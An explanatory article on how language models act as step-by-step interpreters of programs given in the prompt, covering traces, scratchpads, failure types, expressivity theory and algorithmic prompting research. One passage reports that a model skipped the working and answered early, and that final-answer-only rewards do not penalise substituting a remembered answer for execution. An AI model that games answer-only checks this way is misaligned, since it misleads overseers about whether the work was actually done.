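# Language models as step-by-step interpreters of explicitly given programs

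## What it means for a language model to run a program

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a very large body of text to produce more text. People can give a model a procedure, such as the steps of long division, a page of pseudocode or the rules of a small programming language, and ask it to work through the procedure in writing. The model then acts as an interpreter, the software that ordinarily reads a program and carries out its instructions one after another. Since 2014 researchers have studied how faithfully models do this, how long they can keep it up and why they fail.

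A program is any procedure, written in plain words or code, that is stated fully enough for each step to follow from the situation before it. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates planning, which means deciding what steps to take and in what order, from execution, which means carrying them out. Whoever supplies the program has already done the planning, so the model only has to execute it. Execution seems like clerical work, but models that can solve olympiad mathematics still make mistakes in it, partly because of how they produce text.

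### One token at a time

A model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as a word, part of a word or a few digits. The model uses the text so far, called the context, to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, usually a likely one, and adds it to the end of the context. The model then repeats the calculation on the longer text. Once a model has written "7, 22, 11", those numbers are part of its input for the next number, just as the instructions are.

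The loop matters because a single pass through the model can do only a limited amount of sequential computation. Most current language models are transformers, which pass information through a fixed stack of layers. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input makes this computation wider but not deeper, because information can go through only as many stages in one pass as there are layers. Depth grows only when the model writes a token and takes it back in as input. According to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), the depth of the network limits how many operations a model can perform one after another if it writes no intermediate steps, but with T intermediate tokens the limit rises to T.

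The tokens a model writes also serve as memory. A computer stores variables and overwrites them as a program runs. A transformer has no such rewritable store, and *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) describes intermediate tokens as filling this gap. If a variable changes from 22 to 11, the model cannot erase the 22. It writes 11 after it and must then use the later number.

Two experiments show how much models depend on this written record. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a task in which each input token stands for a rearrangement of five objects, and the answer is the combined result of applying them all in order. Models that wrote down the running result after every token solved inputs of every length tested, up to 128 tokens. When the researchers erased that record just before the answer, accuracy fell to chance, one in sixty. When they erased the written working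 of open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of competition mathematics problems, accuracy dropped by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, to do long multiplication with written working, then changed one number partway through the working. In one case, they changed a carry from 2 to 4, and the model gave 8493 × 7 as 59471, the result implied by the false carry, instead of 59451. The words around the numbers mattered little, since a model trained on working containing only numbers and symbols did about as well.

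### State, trace and chain of thought

Take this program: if a number is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one; repeat until the number is 1, and count the steps. Starting from 7, which is odd, the first step gives 22. That is even, so the next gives 11, and the run continues as far as 16:

7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16

Four more halvings give 8, 4, 2 and 1, where the run ends. It has seventeen numbers and sixteen steps, of which five are triplings and eleven are halvings. Mathematicians call this the Collatz sequence, but running the program requires no knowledge of it.

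The state of a run is the value of every variable at one moment. Here there are two variables, the current number and the count, so the state starts as (7, 0), becomes (22, 1) after one step and ends as (1, 16). The trace is the written record of the run, with the state after each step. *Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form. A procedure consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule T and a read-out R. Each step computes

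s(k+1) = T(s(k), a(k))

where s(k) is the state after k steps and a(k) the action taken there. When the run stops, R turns the last state into the answer. In the example the actions are "halve" and "triple and add one", and the read-out returns the count. Because every state depends only on the one before, anyone who knows the rules can check the step from 52 to 26 without looking at the rest of the run.

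"Chain of thought" is a looser term for any intermediate text that a model writes before its answer, including plans, doubts and false starts. If that text follows a fixed format and records the intermediate states, it is a scratchpad. A chain of thought may therefore contain a full trace, part of one, or no trace.

An ordinary model can write a chain of thought when prompted, while a reasoning model has been trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long one before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes reinforcement learning as rewarding a model for desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of correctness. The report illustrates the difference between the two kinds of model with a riddle whose answer is a coffee bean. The model without reasoning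 answers "sugar cube" at once and then gives a line-by-line justification. The reasoning model goes through a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before answering with the bean.

A reasoning model still generates one token at a time, but it writes more text before its final answer. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* calls this preliminary text "internal reasoning tokens". The software developer Armin Ronacher points out that it is ordinary text, with special markers that let software separate it from the final answer.

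### Fixed rules and likely continuations

A conventional interpreter can be very small. *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on arithmetic procedures made of lines such as "S3 = S1 + S2" and computes the reference answers with a Python function of about twenty lines. For each line, the function splits the text at the equals sign, looks up the two values on the right, applies the operator and stores the result under the name on the left. It does the same on the ninety-fifth line as on the first. In the paper's sample procedure, one line adds y to x and the next subtracts y again. A person would see that this leads back to x, but the function still carries out both operations.

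A language model looks up values and halves numbers using its weights, the numbers that determine its output, rather than routines that someone wrote. Training has adjusted these weights so that "17" is a very probable, but not certain, continuation where half of 34 should come next. Always choosing the most likely token, as Panda and colleagues did, removes chance and makes a run repeatable, but if that token is wrong, it will be wrong every time. Small risks of error at each step add up over a long run, so Sinha and colleagues measure horizon length, the number of steps at which the share of flawless runs falls below a chosen level, usually one half. They note that models lack the correctness guarantees of traditional machines.

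Models have an advantage over interpreters because they accept instructions in ordinary language. An interpreter stops with an error message when it reaches a line outside its grammar, whereas a model will usually produce some output, which allows a kind of failure that interpreters do not have.

### Three kinds of failure

Suppose a user writes out the halving and tripling rules, tells a model to start from 7 and stop at 1, and asks how long the run is. The user wants the number of steps, 16. The model might respond in any of these ways:

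| Written trace | Answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| All seventeen numbers of the run above, from 7 down to 1 | 16 | None |
| The same seventeen numbers | 17 | Specification |
| 7, 22, 11, 34, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 8 | Execution |
| 7, 22, 11, 34, 17, 52, 26, 12, 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 16 | Execution |
| None; the model reproduces a remembered answer | 16 | Substitution |

A **specification failure** occurs when the instructions fit more than one procedure and the model runs one that the user did not intend. For example, "How long is the run?" can mean "count the steps" or "count the numbers", and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) has an entry for each. For the number 7, *A006577* counts 16 steps and *A008908* counts 17 numbers. Both entries include a short Python program, and the two programs compute their counts in the same way except that one starts the counter at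 0 and the other at 1. The English question doesn't specify which count is wanted, so a model that answers 17 when the user wanted the number of steps has made no mistake in its working.

An **execution failure** is a mistake in carrying out the intended procedure: the model gets a step wrong, skips one or stops early. In the third row of the table, it halves 34 and gets 16. Every later step is correct, so seven of the eight steps follow the rules, but the answer is still off by half. Sinha and colleagues distinguish two scores for this reason. Step accuracy measures whether each step is correct given the state just before it, even if that state is wrong, so this run gets credit for seven steps. Task accuracy measures whether the run is free of mistakes up to a given point, so this run fails from the fourth step on.

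**Substitution** means that the instructions specify the procedure but the model uses another method. In the simplest case, the model relies on memory. The OEIS has published the step count for 7, and a model that has seen the number in training can produce it without computing anything. A model can also use a valid shortcut. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) uses a formula that jumps from one odd number, n, to another further down the sequence. If n + 1 = 2^k × m, with m odd, the sequence climbs to 3^k × m − 1 and then halves until it reaches an odd number. For 7, n + 1 is 2³ × 1, so the sequence climbs to 26 and falls to 13. Two more jumps lead from 13 to 5 and from 5 to 1. The three jumps cover seven, four and five ordinary steps, which makes 16. This count is correct, but a model that finds it this way has not followed the procedure the user gave.

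Charton and Narayanan trained small transformers to make single jumps of this kind without writing any intermediate steps, and the best of them were right on 99.7% of test inputs. These models had no program to follow, so they were not substituting anything, but they show that a transformer can compress several steps into one answer. In over 90% of their errors, the models did the arithmetic correctly but repeated it the wrong number of times.

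A model can also take shortcuts when its working looks complete. In the multiplication experiment, Zhu and colleagues changed a carry in a problem where one factor was 1000. The model's next digit followed the change, but its product did not. The model had apparently copied the other number, as one does when multiplying by 1.

Whether a model's answer reflects a specification failure or a substitution depends on the wording of the request. OEIS's *A006666* lists 11 for the number 7, which is the step count if each tripling and the halving that must follow it count as one step. Charton and Narayanan define the sequence that way. If a user asks only for "the number of Collatz steps from 7", 11 is a defensible answer, but if the user specifies tripling as a separate step, a model that answers 11 has replaced the procedure with a more familiar one. Before faulting the model, a researcher must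 show that the instructions allowed only one reading.

### Why a correct answer is weak evidence

In the fourth row of the table, the model halves 26 and gets 12 instead of 13. It then goes through 6 and 3, which don't belong in the run, but still returns the correct count of 16 because 12 and 13 are both nine steps from 1. Such coincidences are common in this sequence. According to OEIS, 31 of the numbers up to 100 have the same step count as the next number, and so do 4,964,705 of the numbers up to ten million, nearly half. So when a model is off by one somewhere among large numbers, the chance that its final count is still correct is close to even. A program that returned the last number instead of the count would be an even worse test, since every run that ends properly ends at 1.

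Grading only the final answer can thus credit a faulty run or no run at all, and it can penalize a faultless one, as with the answer 17. Panda and colleagues argue more generally that final-answer accuracy alone does not show whether a model executed the procedure in the prompt. In their tests, one large open-weight model from OpenAI frequently answered very early, often without writing any intermediate steps. Reinforcement learning that checks only the final answer would do little to discourage this, since a model gets the same reward whether it remembers the answer 16 or traces the program to reach it.

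Reading the trace catches the false step from 26 to 12, but it does not establish what the network computed, because the text a model writes need not describe its internal work. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that transformers could gain accuracy from meaningless dots written in place of a chain of thought. The gain appeared on problems whose parts a model can work on in parallel, unlike a long program in which every step needs the previous result. A proof by He and colleagues shows that no filler can replace the content of the chain on tasks too serial for a fixed number of passes. The text must contain the intermediate results of those tasks, even if not in a form that people can read.

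A complete and correct trace is therefore good evidence that a model ran the program if the run is long and the inputs are new, but much weaker evidence if the run is short or well known. The Collatz run from 7 is both short and well known. Whole Collatz trajectories are in print, so a model could recall all seventeen numbers from memory. Panda and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly choosing both the inputs and which earlier values each step uses, which leaves very little that a model could have memorized.

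## Learning to predict program output, 2014 to 2021

Research on this question began with *Learning to Execute* (Zaremba and Sutskever, 2014), which trained a neural network to read a short Python program and produce the number that the program would print. The network had no room to write out intermediate steps. Researchers now call this task output prediction. One of the programs sets j to 8584, adds 920 to it eight times, then adds 1500 and 7567 and prints the result, 25011.

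The network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, an older design than the transformer. An LSTM reads one character at a time and after each one updates a fixed number of internal values, which are its only memory of the text so far. This one had about 2.5 million parameters and had to learn all its Python and arithmetic from the training examples, including that "+" means addition and that 7 comes after 6.

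An LSTM reads a program only once, so Zaremba and Sutskever used programs that can be evaluated in a single pass with constant memory. The programs could contain additions, subtractions, multiplications, assignments, if-statements and loops, but not loops inside other loops. Each program ended by printing one integer. Two settings controlled the difficulty. "Length" was the number of digits in the integers, and "nesting" was the number of times the generator could combine operations.

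The network also needed a curriculum, a planned order of easy and hard examples. The usual kind starts with one-digit numbers and moves on whenever progress stops, but it sometimes gave worse results than no curriculum. On programs, the best results came from combining examples that followed the usual curriculum with examples of random difficulty up to the target. Zaremba and Sutskever hypothesized that a network trained only on easy examples spreads them over its whole memory and then has to reorganize that memory when it is trained on longer numbers. With the combined curriculum, the network reached 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers.

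### Scoring digits and scoring answers

The 99% figure is the share of individual characters predicted correctly. When the network predicted the third digit of an answer, for example, Zaremba and Sutskever gave it the correct first two, even if it had predicted them wrongly. They noted that it would almost surely have scored lower if it had generated whole answers without this help. Even with 99% accuracy per character, roughly one sum in ten would contain a mistake if errors were independent.

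On programs, this scoring gives a lot of credit to answers that are only roughly right. One program starts from 1079 and adds 4729 ten times, which gives 48369. The network trained with the combined curriculum answered 48009, which has four of six characters right, counting the full stop that ends every output. But a network can get the final 9 without adding, because adding a number ten times leaves the last digit unchanged, and it can get the 48 at the front from an estimate.

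Zaremba and Sutskever printed many such predictions, including ten for programs with six-digit numbers and a nesting of two. The network got four of the ten exactly right, and in all four the answer was the last number in the program. The other six required arithmetic, and it missed them all. In other examples it picked the correct branch of an if-statement when the correct number came first, so it was not just copying the end of the text. Zaremba and Sutskever wrote that they did not know how much the network relied on memorization, and that finding out would take test programs very different from the training programs.

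*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) repeated the task without supplying correct digits. On programs of length up to five and nesting up to two, an LSTM got 53% of characters right but only 12% of complete outputs. A standard transformer got 71% and 29%. The Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly so that the number of rounds can grow with the input, got 89% and 63%.

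In *Learning to Execute Programs with Instruction Pointer Attention Graph Neural Networks*, Bieber, Sutton and colleagues (2020) built a network with two parts of an interpreter, a state and a pointer to the line that runs next. They trained it on simple programs and tested it on more complex ones, where it did better than more general designs. They also gave the network fewer steps than a real run of the program would take, and it learned shortcuts that fit within that limit instead of following the program step by step.

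*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a language model with 137 billion parameters could write many short Python functions from a description but was poor at predicting what such functions return. Given a function's code and an input, it was right 16.4% of the time. When the code was replaced with an English description and two examples of inputs and outputs, it was right 28.6% of the time. Adding the code to the description and examples lowered the score to 24.6%. Because the code determines the output and the examples do not, a system that executed the code would have scored higher with the code than without it.

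### Writing the steps down

Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, used the same models but changed the task, so that a model wrote its intermediate results into a scratchpad before answering. In their format, the working for 48 + 76 looks like this:

```
4 8 + 7 6 , C: 0
4 + 7 , 4 C: 1
, 2 4 C: 1
1 2 4
```

Every line holds the complete state of the addition. Each of the first three lists the digits still to be added, then the digits of the answer so far, then the carry after "C:". The first step adds 8 and 6, writes 4 and carries 1.

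Nye and colleagues trained models with 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Models with a scratchpad learned to add above a certain size, while models that answered directly failed at every size. On numbers with nine or ten digits, the models that answered directly failed completely, but larger scratchpad models did better than smaller ones.

Nye and colleagues tested whether scratchpads helped only because they put more information into each training example. They took models that had learned to add with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the extra information alone does not seem to explain the gain, and the models had to write the steps while solving the problem.

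For polynomials, the scratchpad listed the value of each term and then the total. For Python, it was a full trace, which alternated between the line that runs and the values of all variables. Take a function that doubles its input v twice, using a counter n. Called with 5, it has this trace, slightly simplified:

```
n = 2          v: 5, n: 2
while n > 0    v: 5, n: 2
n -= 1         v: 5, n: 1
v *= 2         v: 10, n: 1
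while n > 0    v: 10, n: 1
n -= 1         v: 10, n: 0
v *= 2         v: 20, n: 0
while n > 0    v: 20, n: 0
return v       output: 20
```

The table gives the accuracies. "Prompted" means that the prompt included a few worked examples, and "fine-tuned" means that the model was trained further on the task. The fine-tuned polynomial model had 8 billion parameters, and all the others had about 137 billion.

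| Task | Direct prediction | Scratchpad |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomials, prompted | 8.8% | 20.1% |
| Polynomials, fine-tuned | 31.8% | 50.7% |
| Simple generated Python programs, prompted | 11% | 26.5% |
| Simple generated Python programs, fine-tuned | 20% | 41.5% |
| Human-written Python, fine-tuned on 374 tasks | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, plus 17,000 programs written by the model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
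| The same, plus two larger collections of Python | not reported | 26.6% |

The 26.5% accuracy depends on lenient scoring. The prompted model kept the variable's old name in the last line of the trace instead of calling it "output", and its accuracy was about zero under strict scoring.

The human-written programs were a harder test, because a task counted as solved only if the model predicted the right output for all three of its inputs. When trained on only 374 tasks, the scratchpad model did worse than direct prediction. Nye and colleagues then had the model write thousands of new programs and ran them in a real Python interpreter to get correct traces. Training on these programs more than tripled the scratchpad score and halved the direct one. The final scratchpad model scored 26.6%, compared with 10.3% for the best direct-prediction model, but it had also trained on millions of extra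 examples that no direct-prediction model received, so the gap is not due to the scratchpad alone. All these scores come from 212 tasks whose traces fit into 512 tokens.

Because the models wrote traces, Nye and colleagues could check these as well as the final answers. After training on the 374 tasks, the scratchpad model gave the right output in 24.6% of individual runs, but its trace was fully correct in only 6.7%. Nearly three quarters of its right answers therefore followed a faulty trace. With the most training data, the figures were 46.0% and 41.9%, so fewer than one in ten right answers followed a faulty trace. Later work has continued to train models on execution traces, for example *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025).

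### What a single pass can compute

Nye and colleagues argued that direct prediction was difficult partly because a fixed number of layers limits what a model can compute in a single pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit of this kind by comparing transformers with circuits of simple gates, such as threshold gates, which count how many of their inputs are 1 and compare the count with a fixed number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another.

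They proved that for a transformer with d layers, a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d can compute the same result, where s is the depth needed to add up a list of numbers. This depth does not depend on the input length, n. Computer scientists call the class of problems that such circuits can solve TC⁰. The proof assumes that the numbers inside the transformer have about log n bits of precision, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than real models use.

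Under a standard conjecture, TC⁰ excludes some very simple programs. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves to the next according to the symbol it reads. If the conjecture holds, no transformer can simulate every such machine in a single pass on inputs of any length. The task on which He and colleagues erased the running result is of this kind. It involves combining rearrangements of five objects, and the state is the current arrangement.

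The theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that real transformers could still solve hard problems on short ones. A model may therefore be able to run a short program without writing out the steps, and researchers have since measured how few steps current models can run this way.

In the same paper, Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that transformers can follow certain instructions. They constructed a transformer with 2d layers that receives a description of any threshold circuit of depth d, together with an input, and computes the circuit's output. The circuit description is a program in the prompt, which the transformer interprets in one pass. The transformer uses two layers for each level of gates, so a program with more levels needs a larger model.

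### What written steps add

A model can do more computation by writing intermediate tokens, without being larger. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much computational power these tokens add for an input of n tokens.

| Written steps | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n |
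| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can do, and some harder problems |
| A polynomial in n, such as n² | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem that log n steps would help a transformer solve, where n is the number of input tokens. For 1,000 tokens, log n is about ten. With about n steps, a transformer can write down the state of a finite-state machine after each symbol. With about n² steps, it can determine whether one node in a directed graph can be reached from another. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that even a small increase in the number of steps makes new problems solvable.

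The results come from a comparison with Turing machines, which are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and can run any algorithm. If TIME(t) stands for the problems that a Turing machine solves in about t steps, SPACE(t) for those it solves with about t cells of memory, and CoT(t) for those a transformer solves with t written tokens, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

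The left side means a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token per step. Each token records the machine's new internal state, the symbols it wrote and the directions it moved. To produce the next token, the transformer adds up all the moves so far to find the current position on the tape, then looks for the latest token that records a write there. The right side holds because a computer can simulate the transformer by storing the written tokens and recomputing each pass in a small amount of memory.

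The construction for the left side assumes that precision grows slowly with the length of the text. It also assumes that attention, the mechanism by which a transformer takes information from other tokens, selects only tokens before the current one, gives equal weight to every token it selects, and ignores the rest. Merrill and Sabharwal also slightly generalize the step in which a transformer rescales its internal numbers. The upper limits do not depend on the assumptions about attention and rescaling.

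A transformer can imitate a universal Turing machine, which takes another machine's program as part of its input. So a single set of weights exists that could let a transformer run any program in its prompt, given enough tokens to write. But the proof only shows that such weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal choose the weights to fit the machine, whereas training adjusts weights until they do well on a limited set of examples, and a shortcut may do well on those too. Merrill and Sabharwal state that their upper limits apply to whatever a transformer might learn, but that their positive results do not imply that it can learn to use written steps effectively.

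Addition is in TC⁰, so the theorem does not rule out doing it in a single pass, but not every transformer in the early experiments learned to do so. Dehghani and colleagues' standard transformer learned to add short numbers perfectly, while the models that Nye and colleagues trained to add directly failed at every size they tried. Written steps made addition learnable in Nye and colleagues' experiments, although *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that such steps helped only on inherently sequential tasks and not on tasks in TC⁰.

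Letting a model write out intermediate steps was not enough either. After training on 374 tasks, Nye and colleagues' scratchpad model traced all three runs correctly on only 0.9% of the test tasks. Adding the 17,000 programs to the training data raised this to 13.1% with no change to the architecture. From 2022, researchers also tried to teach models a procedure without further training by spelling out the whole algorithm in the prompt.

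## Writing the whole algorithm into the prompt, 2022 and 2023

By 2022 large language models could learn a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. It worked for arithmetic on short numbers but failed on long ones. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) hypothesized that existing prompts left too much room for interpretation, so a model could settle on a procedure that fit the examples but was not the intended one. On this view, many errors that looked like failures to carry out a procedure occurred because the prompt had not fully specified it.

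They tried to remove this ambiguity with the algorithmic prompt, whose worked examples spell out every step of an algorithm and the rule behind each step. It raised accuracy on long sums from about 10% to 90%, although their own comparisons suggest that ambiguity was only part of the problem.

### Why a few examples fit many procedures

The philosopher Saul Kripke, interpreting Ludwig Wittgenstein, described the difficulty using addition itself. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply his argument to language models. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All the sums this person has done fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

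x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

When asked for 68 + 57, the person could answer 125 or 5 and be consistent with every earlier sum. More examples would rule out this quus rule, but not a version with a higher threshold.

Ordinary examples can also fit more than one rule. Zhou and colleagues taught addition with 128 + 367, 9980 + 29 and 802 + 7145, which contain eleven columns of digits. In the four columns that produce a carry, the digits and any incoming carry add up to 10 or 15. In the other seven, they add up to 4, 7 or 9. The examples therefore fit both the correct rule, "carry 1 when the sum is 10 or more", and a false one, "carry 1 when the sum ends in 0 or 5". Under the false rule, 16 + 27 comes to 33 instead of 43, because 6 + 7 = 13 produces no carry.

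People reject the false rule because they already know how to add. A language model was also trained on examples of addition, but Zhou and colleagues argue that it can't be relied on to use the correct rule by default.

Researchers can measure which rule a model prefers. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave versions of GPT-3 sixteen labelled texts in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one set, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review, so the label could stand for either the opinion or the subject. They then tested the models on texts where the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

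The models often clearly preferred one feature over another, such as opinion over subject or punctuation. Averaged over many pairs of features, a version trained to follow instructions used the less conventional feature 30.5% of the time. A written instruction to use that feature raised the share to 54.7%. An explanation after each example raised it to 64.3%, so more than a third of the answers still followed the other feature.

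*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compares examples that several rules could explain with examples that point more clearly to one. Accuracy was consistently higher with the clearer examples, and the gap generally grew as the prompt included more of them. The tasks need only a short answer, so the results support the idea that ambiguity matters but don't show how much it matters in a long procedure.

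### One sum, written three ways

The simplest prompt gives only the question and the answer:

```
128 + 367 = 495
```

This leaves out the whole procedure. It doesn't show that addition works column by column, starting on the right, or that one column can affect the next. The model also has no room to write intermediate results.

For a chain-of-thought prompt, Zhou and colleagues had a model write the working itself, after the phrase "let's think step by step":

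```
128 + 367 = 128 + 300 + 67 = 428 + 67 = 495
```

The working now shows a strategy of breaking up the second number and adding it in parts. But the last step goes from 428 + 67 to 495 without showing the carry from 8 + 7. The prompt also doesn't specify how finely to break up a number. In its other examples, 29 becomes 20 and 9, while 7145 becomes 7000, 100 and 45, with the 45 left whole. These unexplained additions get harder with longer numbers.

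The algorithmic prompt writes out every column. In shortened form, with "mod 10" for the remainder after division by 10, it looks like this:

```
First: [1,2,8]   Second: [3,6,7]   Carry: 0
8 + 7 + 0 = 15   15 mod 10 = 5     Answer: [5]
(15 - 5)/10 = 1, so the new carry is 1

First: [1,2]     Second: [3,6]     Carry: 1
2 + 6 + 1 = 9    9 mod 10 = 9      Answer: [9,5]
(9 - 9)/10 = 0, so the new carry is 0

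First: [1]       Second: [3]       Carry: 0
1 + 3 + 0 = 4    4 mod 10 = 4      Answer: [4,9,5]
(4 - 4)/10 = 0, so the new carry is 0

First: []        Second: []        Carry: 0
No digits and no carry are left. The answer is 495.
```

If a column adds up to s, including the incoming carry, the digit to write down is d = s mod 10 and the new carry is (s − d)/10. For 13, this gives a digit of 3 and a carry of 1, which is evidence against the false rule about sums ending in 0 or 5. Each step also repeats the complete state, as in a scratchpad.

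Even this version gives the formula only with particular numbers, and it relies on the model knowing what division and remainders are. The example 128 + 367 doesn't show what to do when one number is shorter or when a carry is left at the end, but the other two examples do. In 9980 + 29, the second number runs out of digits early and the last carry becomes a fifth digit. In 802 + 7145, the first number runs out.

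### How much the detail helped

Zhou and colleagues tested these prompts on code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex, a language model for code. The three addition examples had answers of up to five digits, and the roughly 2,000 test questions had answers of two to nineteen digits. They also wrote algorithmic prompts for subtraction, multiplication and parity (whether a list of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones). They compared the results with the best available baseline for each task.

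| Task | Longest example in the prompt | Length tested | Algorithmic prompt | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 5 digits | 19 digits | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 5 digits | 14 digits | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 6 digits | 7 digits | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Parity | 8 items | 20 items | 95.0% | 50.0% |

The lengths refer to the answer in the arithmetic tasks and to the list in the parity task. The baseline for parity is chance. The algorithmic prompt still gave about 80% accuracy on lists of up to 30 items.

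Codex could multiply a number of up to three digits by one digit fairly reliably without writing out any steps, so the multiplication prompt left those products to the model and spelled out only how to split up the numbers and add the results. At least one of the two factors was always below 1,000.

An accuracy of 90.5% on nineteen-digit sums was high for 2022. If errors were independent and equally likely in every column, it would mean that the model got about 99.5% of columns right.

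Answer-only and chain-of-thought prompts both lost accuracy as the numbers grew. The scratchpad format of Nye and colleagues, which had worked after training on 100,000 sums, did extremely badly when the prompt gave only a few examples. The format records each digit and carry but not how to compute them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that its rigidity steered the model away from remembered answers without making the rule clear enough to use instead. Adding an equation for each column raised accuracy sharply.

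One of their comparisons does not fit the ambiguity hypothesis so well. They wrote a prompt with instructions but no worked sums, much like the Tower of Hanoi pseudocode that researchers gave models in 2025. It explained in plain English that addition goes from right to left and that a column sum above 9 adds 1 to the next column. This made the carry rule unambiguous, but accuracy still fell as the numbers grew. The answer format had room only for the two numbers and their total, so the model could not write down the carries.

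The algorithmic prompt made the procedure clearer and also had the model write out the state after each small step. The overall scores combine these two effects, so the best evidence for each comes from changing one part of the prompt at a time.

### Removing and falsifying steps

Zhou and colleagues first removed the equation for calculating the carry. The prompt still showed that 8 + 7 + 0 makes 15 and that the next carry is 1, but no longer showed (15 − 5)/10 = 1. Accuracy dropped considerably, especially on long sums. Since the prompt still showed the state at each step, this is their clearest evidence that an unexplained rule can cause errors.

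In another version, they stopped repeating the remaining digits at each step, so the model had to find, say, the second digit of the original list. Accuracy dropped too. They count this change as a loss of clarity, but "the second digit" has only one meaning. A better explanation is that the model finds it easier to take the last digit of a fresh copy each time than to find a digit whose position keeps changing. If so, the repeated lists prevented execution failures, not specification failures.

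The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. Replacing most of the English with symbols lowered it slightly, and replacing the labels "Len" and "Max" with the meaningless "VBZ" and "UXO" lowered it further. With the misleading labels "Str" and "Min", accuracy fell sharply, even though the worked steps were otherwise the same and showed how to use each label. The model still interpreted the program partly through what it had learned about those words in training.

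The researchers put errors into the worked steps to test whether the model was learning from them. This was an open question because Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) had found, in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, that random labels in the examples barely reduced accuracy on a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, across 12 models. In those tasks the examples mainly showed the model what kind of text to expect and what the possible answers were. A model might likewise copy the layout of an algorithmic prompt while adding the numbers by some other method.

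Zhou and colleagues changed a digit in the column equations but left the totals alone, so that a step might read 8 + 6 + 0 = 15 instead of 8 + 7 + 0 = 15. Accuracy fell only slightly when a minority of steps contained such errors, but it fell almost to zero when every step did. The layout had not changed, so the model was evidently using the content of the equations.

This does not quite prove that the model follows whatever rule it is shown. The worked examples combined false equations with correct answers, so they did not demonstrate any sensible alternative procedure. A more direct test would use a consistent but unfamiliar rule, such as carrying at 8 instead of 10, and check whether the model gives the answers that follow from it.

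Occasional errors in a prompt have a larger effect on some other tasks. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models have to work out an arithmetic operator from examples, one of which is corrupted. The results suggest that models can represent both the correct and the corrupted rule internally but then fail to choose the correct one. Zhou and colleagues' prompts may have been less affected by errors because each contained many correct steps to outweigh the false ones.

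They also checked the model's written working and found that all the intermediate steps were correct whenever the final sum was. This is much stronger evidence than a high score alone that the model executed the algorithm, especially as Codex could rarely solve the longest sums without it.

### Where the addition runs went wrong

Judging by the percentages in Zhou and colleagues' error analysis, about 78 of the roughly 2,000 sums were wrong. The model always added two digits and a carry correctly, and it miscalculated the new carry in only about four of the wrong answers. In more than half of the wrong answers, it miscopied the remaining digits of the second number from one step to the next. It also sometimes miscounted the digits of a number or lost part of the answer it had built up.

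Most errors came early in a run, when the lists of remaining digits were longest. A nineteen-digit sum starts with lists far longer than any in the prompt, although only its later steps go beyond the number of steps shown there. The model had learned what to do in each column, and most of its remaining mistakes were in keeping track of the state.

### Combining algorithms

A useful interpreter has to run more than one program. Zhou and colleagues put two addition and four subtraction examples into one prompt, and the model chose the right algorithm for each question with almost no loss of accuracy on addition. Subtraction was harder because its algorithm took about twice as many steps. Removing the addition examples lowered accuracy on subtraction, which recovered only when the researchers added two more subtraction examples. They note that writing the prompt took considerable work and that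 the best results required examples of every combination of positive and negative numbers.

Some prompts also combined smaller algorithms into larger ones. To add several numbers, the model added the first two, then added each remaining number to the result. To multiply 3 by 7, it computed 7 + 7 + 7. The model did much better when the prompt contained two ordinary additions, one sum of three numbers and one multiplication than when it showed only the new task. Apparently the model could reuse the addition procedure inside a longer one.

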